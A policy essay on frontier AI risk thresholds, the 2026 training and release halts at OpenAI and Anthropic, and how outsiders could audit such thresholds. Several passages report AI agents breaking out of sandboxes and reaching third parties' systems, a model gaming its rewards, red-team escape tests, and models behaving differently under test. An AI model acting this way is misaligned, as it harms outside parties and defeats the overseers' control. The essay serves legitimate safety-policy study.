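According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this conclusion the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, and that it might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one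 of its models over cyber concerns.

The threshold worked well as a trigger. OpenAI acted on evaluations from the previous few days, before it had proof and before Astra had attacked anyone. But its framework did not specify the controls in much detail, so the company had to write much of the restart condition during the halt. On 18 August, OpenAI still had many Astra workloads to move to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, which is sensible because that work produces the evidence for restarting.

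On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In support, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in one test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These rates don't include requests blocked by separate filters. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

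These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not publish a pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough. If OpenAI had announced on 7 August that Astra needed to refuse at least 90%, the same result would have been much better evidence that the halt ended for the right reason.

OpenAI released the model in September but initially limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Restricting access this way is a partial halt, because OpenAI withheld the function that triggered the threshold and sold the rest. The profiles contain little about partial halts, although these may be the most useful kind, since they let companies respect a threshold without losing the whole product. OpenAI warned that the new checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

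### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's other pauses followed incidents. In July, while taking a cybersecurity test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed the runs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

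A good procedure would probably have stopped some of this work earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that worrying behaviour had appeared in testing before the attack. A company could treat such behaviour as a reason to halt, for example by stopping a type of test the first time an agent deliberately leaves its permitted environment. It could then act before a third party is harmed, whereas NIST's criterion that "severe harms are actually occurring" is met only once the harm has begun.

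Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing AI development means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. This is a good argument for restart conditions over deadlines, since a two-week pause could be longer or shorter than the repairs require.

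OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet, although OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that a single failure would not allow this. The restart test may have been too weak, or OpenAI may not yet have applied the controls everywhere, since in August it said only that it had "started implementing" them. Either way, writing new requirements was not enough to show that they worked.

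OpenAI used better evidence in September, when it paused again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. This is a much harder test of safeguards than confirming that they exist. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI also improved its monitoring and its means of shutting systems down.

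The company's conclusion was narrow: it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open routes that would take more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not question the evidence before training resumed.

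### The withdrawn release

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

This is the hardest of the six halts to classify. There was no attack, and OpenAI has not linked the decision to a numbered threshold. It seems to have been a judgement by people who had seen the test results. This is encouraging in one way, because the company acted on its staff's warnings before customers had the model. But such a halt depends on researchers speaking up and managers listening, and there appears to be no published condition for ending it.

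A written threshold could have covered this case fairly easily. In August, OpenAI had measured how often Astra tried to attack its surroundings and found no attempts. A rule that no later version may do worse on the same tests would have blocked a less reliable successor automatically. But developers can train a model to pass a familiar test, so OpenAI would have to keep some tests secret from the teams that train its models.

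### Anthropic's pauses

A halt in development can be small. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was gaming its rewards. It threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks. A developer that saves copies regularly can do this often without losing much work, which makes it a good first response to an ambiguous warning.

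In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month, because staff were creating environments faster than its review system could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer.

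These were among the clearest restart conditions that any company published in 2026, but the incidents still happened. Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests in an outside company's environment that should have had no internet access. Anthropic concluded that its work in the spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The procedure was good, but Anthropic had applied it to the wrong list of activities. A company setting the scope of a halt should therefore cover every place its model runs, including places it does not own.

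After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Anthropic resumed its own tests once it had a program that could block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a human. Outside testers had to commit to practices such as stating explicitly what the model may and may not access. By 31 August, most training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

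A capability threshold might not have caught the problem. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour. Companies cannot write every trigger in advance, so a halting procedure must also let them stop for reasons they did not foresee.

The November halt was different because Anthropic did not attribute it to an incident. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic has used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities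 in its internal systems.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, to slow the process by which AI improves its successors. Amodei has recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own rule is much weaker.

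The delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never pause without a significant lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic paused. Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's duty to pause but left it free to do so, and it is equally free to resume.

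The delay also had little to do with Anthropic's thresholds. The company reported meeting its threshold for automated AI research on 10 November, but that threshold does not require a halt. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus of 26 October, which mentioned a decision to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month.

Tech Trenches also doubts that outsiders can learn much from the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. That criticism is fair, although the legal risk of making false statements in a prospectus is some reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic would have made a stronger commitment by stating the security standard in November and letting somebody else confirm in January that it had been met.

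Others think the measures are too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead over China is far shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. If he is right, six weeks might be enough to improve the security of a model's weights but not to learn how to control a far more capable model.

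On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI responded to the problem of competition by proposing limits for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, and a lower score means better predictions.

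Perplexity is easy to measure, and developers could calculate it during training, so it might show early on when a model needs better monitoring. However, the score depends on the text that testers use and has no direct connection to harm. It would be best used as a signal to look more closely, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for compute thresholds. Developers would also have to decide what to do about a company that refused the common limits, because its next release could make the exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies relevant again.

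## Testing whether a threshold can be audited, and who should set it

A common limit on AI development would be useful only if outsiders could tell when a company had crossed it. The same is true of a threshold in a company's own policy. An auditor who finds that a company followed its policy has learned very little if almost any conduct would have counted as following it, so the auditor has to test the threshold before testing the company. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

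1. Would two readers agree on which events count as the harm?
2. Is there a test or estimate that another evaluator could repeat with about the same result?
3. Does the comparison have a fixed date, so that the line stays put when rivals release new models?
4. Does the company act some distance before the line, and has it stated how far?
5. Does crossing the line lead to a stated action, without another decision about whether to act?
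6. Who may change the line, and do they have to publish the change and the reason?

A threshold can still work if the answers to one or two of these questions are weak. But it needs a measure, because otherwise nobody could show that the company had crossed it, and a consequence, because otherwise showing that would make no difference.

### Three thresholds under the tests

The table applies the questions to three thresholds. The first is the example for AI agents that Barrett and colleagues give under MAP 1.5. The second is OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) single out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* as one of the few with numbers. The third is a cyber tier from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy, based mainly on the EU code, for a hypothetical developer.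 METR warns that the code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards attached to them may not be sufficient, so the tier shows how a company might write a threshold but not how strict the threshold should be.

| Question | Berkeley example for agents | OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | METR's example, cyber tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Partly: physical or psychological harm, with no minimum severity | Partly: figures for severe harm, but a long route from faster research to that harm | Partly: "damaging cyberattacks", with no figure |
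| Measure | None | Partly: a fifth of the 2024 time, but no definition of a generation of models | Yes: solves half of the challenges that take a median expert eight hours |
| Baseline | Depends on what developers can currently prevent or detect | Yes: 2024 | Mostly: human experts, with no date |
| Margin | None in the example, though the profile recommends considering one | No fixed size | No fixed size |
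| Consequence | Yes: no development or deployment | Mostly: halt further development until safeguards are adequate | Yes: named safeguards before development and before release |
| Control of the line | The organisation, with no procedure | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by its board | The developer, with a log of changes |

Of the three examples, the Berkeley threshold is the clearest about what a company must do once an agent crosses it, but it has the weakest measure. Nobody can show that an agent has crossed it, because it provides no test for "sufficient capabilities" or "substantial chance". It also covers only failures that developers currently cannot prevent or detect, so an unchanged agent could move from above the threshold to below it when a better monitoring tool becomes available. This is reasonable as safety policy, but an auditor would want to know who judged the tool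 adequate.

Barrett and colleagues meant it as an illustration, and a company could fix it fairly easily. Suppose the company can tolerate its debt-negotiation agent inventing a legal threat in 1 conversation in 500, and sets its threshold at 1 in 1,000 to leave a twofold margin. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent conversations with no invented threats. The company could then write a policy that an auditor could check in full: "We will not release this agent, or any update to it, until testers outside the product team have run 3,000 conversations and found no invented threats. Only the board can change these figures, and it will publish its reasons."

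A limit on the error rate would still let the total number of errors grow with use. *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, a blog post by the vendor Speeki, gives the example of an agent that gets 0.1% of prices wrong, which looks negligible until the agent handles millions of sales. At the same rate, a debt agent that holds a million conversations a year would make 1,000 illegal threats. The company therefore also needs a limit on the count, or a rule that lowers the allowed rate as use grows.

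OpenAI's threshold has the best baseline because it is fixed at 2024, so competitors can't change it. However, OpenAI's example of a new generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, and an auditor would have to accept OpenAI's judgement that a later model was as big a step.

The requirement to keep up the pace for several months also removes any safety margin. If a generation took ten months in 2024, the threshold would be a new generation every two months for, say, four months, so OpenAI would have built two generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. Its High level should give some earlier warning, but an additional threshold, set at building a generation in half the time it took in 2024, would be more useful because it would measure speed.

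METR's tier is the easiest to audit. Two laboratories could give the same model the same eight-hour challenges and compare their results. The eight-hour measure might drift, because experts increasingly work with AI tools and a challenge that takes them eight hours today may take three in a few years. A developer that borrowed the tier should time experts who work without AI and record the date.

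The tier's 50% success rate is a convenient measure of ability, but it is not a safe level of risk, because attackers can try again. A model that solves 20% of the eight-hour challenges is well under the threshold, yet if attempts were independent, it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer worried about repeated attacks would need to set its threshold at a much lower success rate.

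### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk management organisation SaferAI, published grades for the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept their promise in Seoul to publish one. Their 65 criteria come from an earlier paper that adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) and gave a reason for every score. A statement that a company "may" do something scored lower than a statement that it will. They calculated a weighted average for each of four areas, which counted equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

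| Company | Overall score | Score for defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Under 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Under 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Under 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Under 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | Under 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Under 10% |
| Magic | 11% | Under 10% |
| Naver | 10% | Under 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | Under 10% |

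Anthropic had the best framework overall, mostly because of its governance and safeguards, but it was among the nine of the twelve companies that scored under 10% for defining how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest on risk tolerance because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from long-running scams. xAI also gives figures for misuse, namely more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. None of the twelve states how probable such an outcome may be before it considers the risk intolerable. Almost all of them scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on their tolerance.

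The companies could improve by copying one another. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. But it would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes risk tolerance, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can adopt governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development. If so, a company that copied the others could gain a risk officer and an audit committee but would still lack a risk tolerance.

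These percentages look more exact than they are. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and the graders checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a threshold that was far too high. AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on more than their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in this study. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

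The scores near zero are more reliable than the rankings, because it takes little judgement to see whether a company has stated a probability. Even so, the graders may have been a little harsh in finding that no framework sets a measurable limit on how often safeguards may fail, since xAI's limit of failures on fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests seems to be one.

The grades are also becoming outdated. The highest, Anthropic's 34%, is for its May 2025 policy, which is no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues have added a note about the February 2026 rewrite but have not scored the new version.

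Few of the companies had arranged for anybody to check their thresholds. Seven scored 0% for internal audit. G42 scored 90% on external audit for promising one every year. Anthropic scored 75% for an outside review about once a year, but it limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run its tests and filed its reports, but could not question where it had set its thresholds.

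### How thresholds fail

The most common failure is leaving terms undefined. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels", also without a definition. Consequences can be just as vague. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the company free to do nothing.

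An auditor can test whether a company has defined a word in its threshold clearly enough. The auditor invents ten sets of test results, some clearly harmless, some clearly dangerous and most in between, and asks two of the company's evaluators to apply the threshold to them separately. If the evaluators disagree about four of the ten, the company hasn't defined the word well enough to act on it. The exercise takes a day, and the company can do it before it has to apply the threshold to a real model.

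Companies have also changed their thresholds as their models approached them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but the timing was bad. Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026, the same month in which outside reviewers thought the company might plausibly have crossed the old one. Anthropic published a respectable argument for its change.

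Developers sometimes have to revise a threshold because tests go out of date and new dangers appear. METR's August 2025 example had one cyber tier, and in November METR added another for models that can solve half of the challenges that take an expert 40 hours. Adding a higher tier is harmless as long as the lower one does not change.

The simplest protection is to apply both the old and new thresholds to the current model and publish both results. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, everybody can see that the revision changed the result. The EU code (Samwald et al.) provides another check by requiring companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. An auditor can then look closely at any revision made in the months before that date. At least once a year, companies must also assess whether they kept to their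 frameworks and record any failures and the reasons for them.

When a company applies safeguards as a precaution, without finding that its model has crossed a threshold, the threshold remains untested. Doing so is right when the evidence is unclear, and several developers have done it for biological weapons, but other companies may then build on the untested threshold. METR's example tier for chemical and biological weapons covers models that would make it much more likely that non-experts could cause more than 100 deaths. To decide whether a model qualifies, METR points to three models from 2025 whose developers had taken precautions because the models *might* have reached a similar level, and presumes that any model with similar scores on indirect tests qualifies too. A developer that used this tier would be basing its threshold on models that three other companies were unsure about.

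The presumption is precautionary, and METR would drop it if better evidence appeared, such as a laboratory study of how much a model helps novices. Until then, nobody knows whether the threshold is in the right place. But once every new model is presumed to be above the threshold, the company learns nothing from a model crossing it, and staff may stop looking for evidence of how far above it their models are. A company that activates safeguards in this way should record which result would settle the question and when it expects to have it.

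A model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it can also score below a threshold that it would cross in real use.

### Who should set the level

A threshold can pass all six tests and still be a bad one. For example, a company could set it at a 5% yearly chance of a mass poisoning. At present, the company decides whether 5% is too high.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators list the kinds of catastrophe that concern them and set an acceptable probability for each. A developer would then have to show that its activities kept each risk below that probability. Evidence might come from how the model behaves, what researchers can learn about its inner workings, how the company trained it, and how well the company handles security and emergencies.

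Wasil and colleagues illustrate the idea with limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other major threats to national security. They suggest 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and widespread discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for economic shocks and concentration of power. An auditor could not check compliance with these limits as written, because none specifies a time period. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year is a very different policy from 1 in 100,000 per model. The limits are only examples, though, and a regulator could easily add the time period.

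Numbers like these would let people compare companies without access to their models. The invented developer that tolerated 0.002 additional biological attacks a year might call its risk "low" and sound much like its competitors. But if the limit of 1 in 100,000 is yearly, the developer's limit is 200 times as high, and journalists, insurers and customers could ask why.

A number set outside the company would also be less self-serving. The people who choose a company's threshold usually know roughly what its next model can do and what a delay would cost. Even if they are honest, they may find the convenient figure more persuasive.

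The best argument for an outside limit, though, is that no single company can control the combined risk from all of them. If ten developers each keep their risk of a biological catastrophe to 1 in 100,000 a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 10,000. With a hundred developers it is about 1 in 1,000, even though each has stayed within its limit. Only a body that oversees all of them can decide how much total risk the public should bear and divide it among them.

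In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (December 2023), Barrett, Newman and colleagues called for mandatory standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, and for regulators with the powers and resources to enforce them. They cited that year's leadership crisis at OpenAI as evidence that voluntary commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' support. They described their own profile as one small part of what was needed. When they tested it on four models using only public information, they rated steps "Unclear" where they found too little evidence.

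These three sources are not fully independent. Evan Murphy co-wrote the Berkeley profile and *Affirmative safety*, and Siméon Campos co-wrote *Affirmative safety* and the grading study. The sources' arguments should still be judged on their merits, but their agreement should not count as three separate endorsements.

There are four main objections to putting such numbers in a NIST profile. The first is that NIST is not a regulator. It has great expertise in measurement but no mandate to decide how many deaths are tolerable, and under the Texas law its number could even gain legal force. This is a good reason for NIST not to choose the level, but it could still standardise how companies state it. A profile could require every threshold to give a severity, a period, a dated baseline and a range of probabilities, and leave the company to fill them in. The resulting thresholds would at least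 be comparable, unlike those in the twelve frameworks.

Supporters of flexibility reply that contexts differ. Barrett and colleagues call for mandatory criteria, but write in the same article that risk management is not "a one-size-fits-all endeavor". The two positions are compatible if the criteria cover only a few extreme harms, for which context matters least.

Developers also need freedom to choose their methods, and a numerical limit gives them more of it than a list of required controls does. A company could meet the limit with filters, by vetting its users or by removing dangerous material from the training data. Samwald and colleagues similarly recognise in the EU code that a provider may reach equal or better safety by other, more efficient means. This supports flexibility in how developers reduce a risk, but not in how much of it they accept.

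The objection that estimates are too weak is more serious. Cohere, for instance, leaves radiological and nuclear weapons and AI autonomy out of its framework because it considers the research on them immature. Samwald and colleagues instead treat poor data as a reason for precaution. Wasil and colleagues point to nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. But AI developers have nothing comparable to the long records of pump and valve failures that nuclear engineers can use.

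People can decide how much risk is acceptable long before anyone can measure a model's risk well. Weak estimates do rule out some uses of the limit, though. A regulator could hardly fine a company because its estimated risk was 1 in 80,000 when the limit was 1 in 100,000, since the plausible range might run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The regulator could instead use the limit to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues advise companies to do, and enforce those.

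The last objection, that whoever sets a tolerance for harm to the public needs public authority, is the most convincing of the four. It counts against NIST and the Berkeley researchers setting the threshold, but at least as much against the companies doing so. People who might die in an attack have not agreed to the risk and mostly do not share in the profits. A legislature, or an agency that answers to one, can hear from them before it decides, and voters can remove the politicians responsible for a bad decision.

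Public bodies would have to work out a threshold for AI and not just borrow a figure from another field. In the United States, the risk of death from reactor accidents must stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that people face. If those other risks killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, the limit would be 1 in 2 million a year. That may be sensible for people who live near a power station, but applied to all 8 billion people on Earth, it would allow AI to kill about 4,000 people a year.

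Governments may also take years to act, or may set the limit too high. California has set a severity level and the EU has set a procedure, but neither has chosen a probability. Until someone does, omitting one from a profile is not neutral, because it leaves the choice to developers.

In the meantime, researchers could add default limits to a voluntary profile. A developer would either adopt each default or publish its reasons for choosing a different figure. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company 0% for justifying departures from industry norms on risk tolerance, which is unsurprising because such norms barely exist. The defaults would have no more democratic authority than a company's own choices, so their drafters should state whom they consulted and how widely the answers varied. They should also set a date on which the defaults lapse unless a public body has confirmed them.
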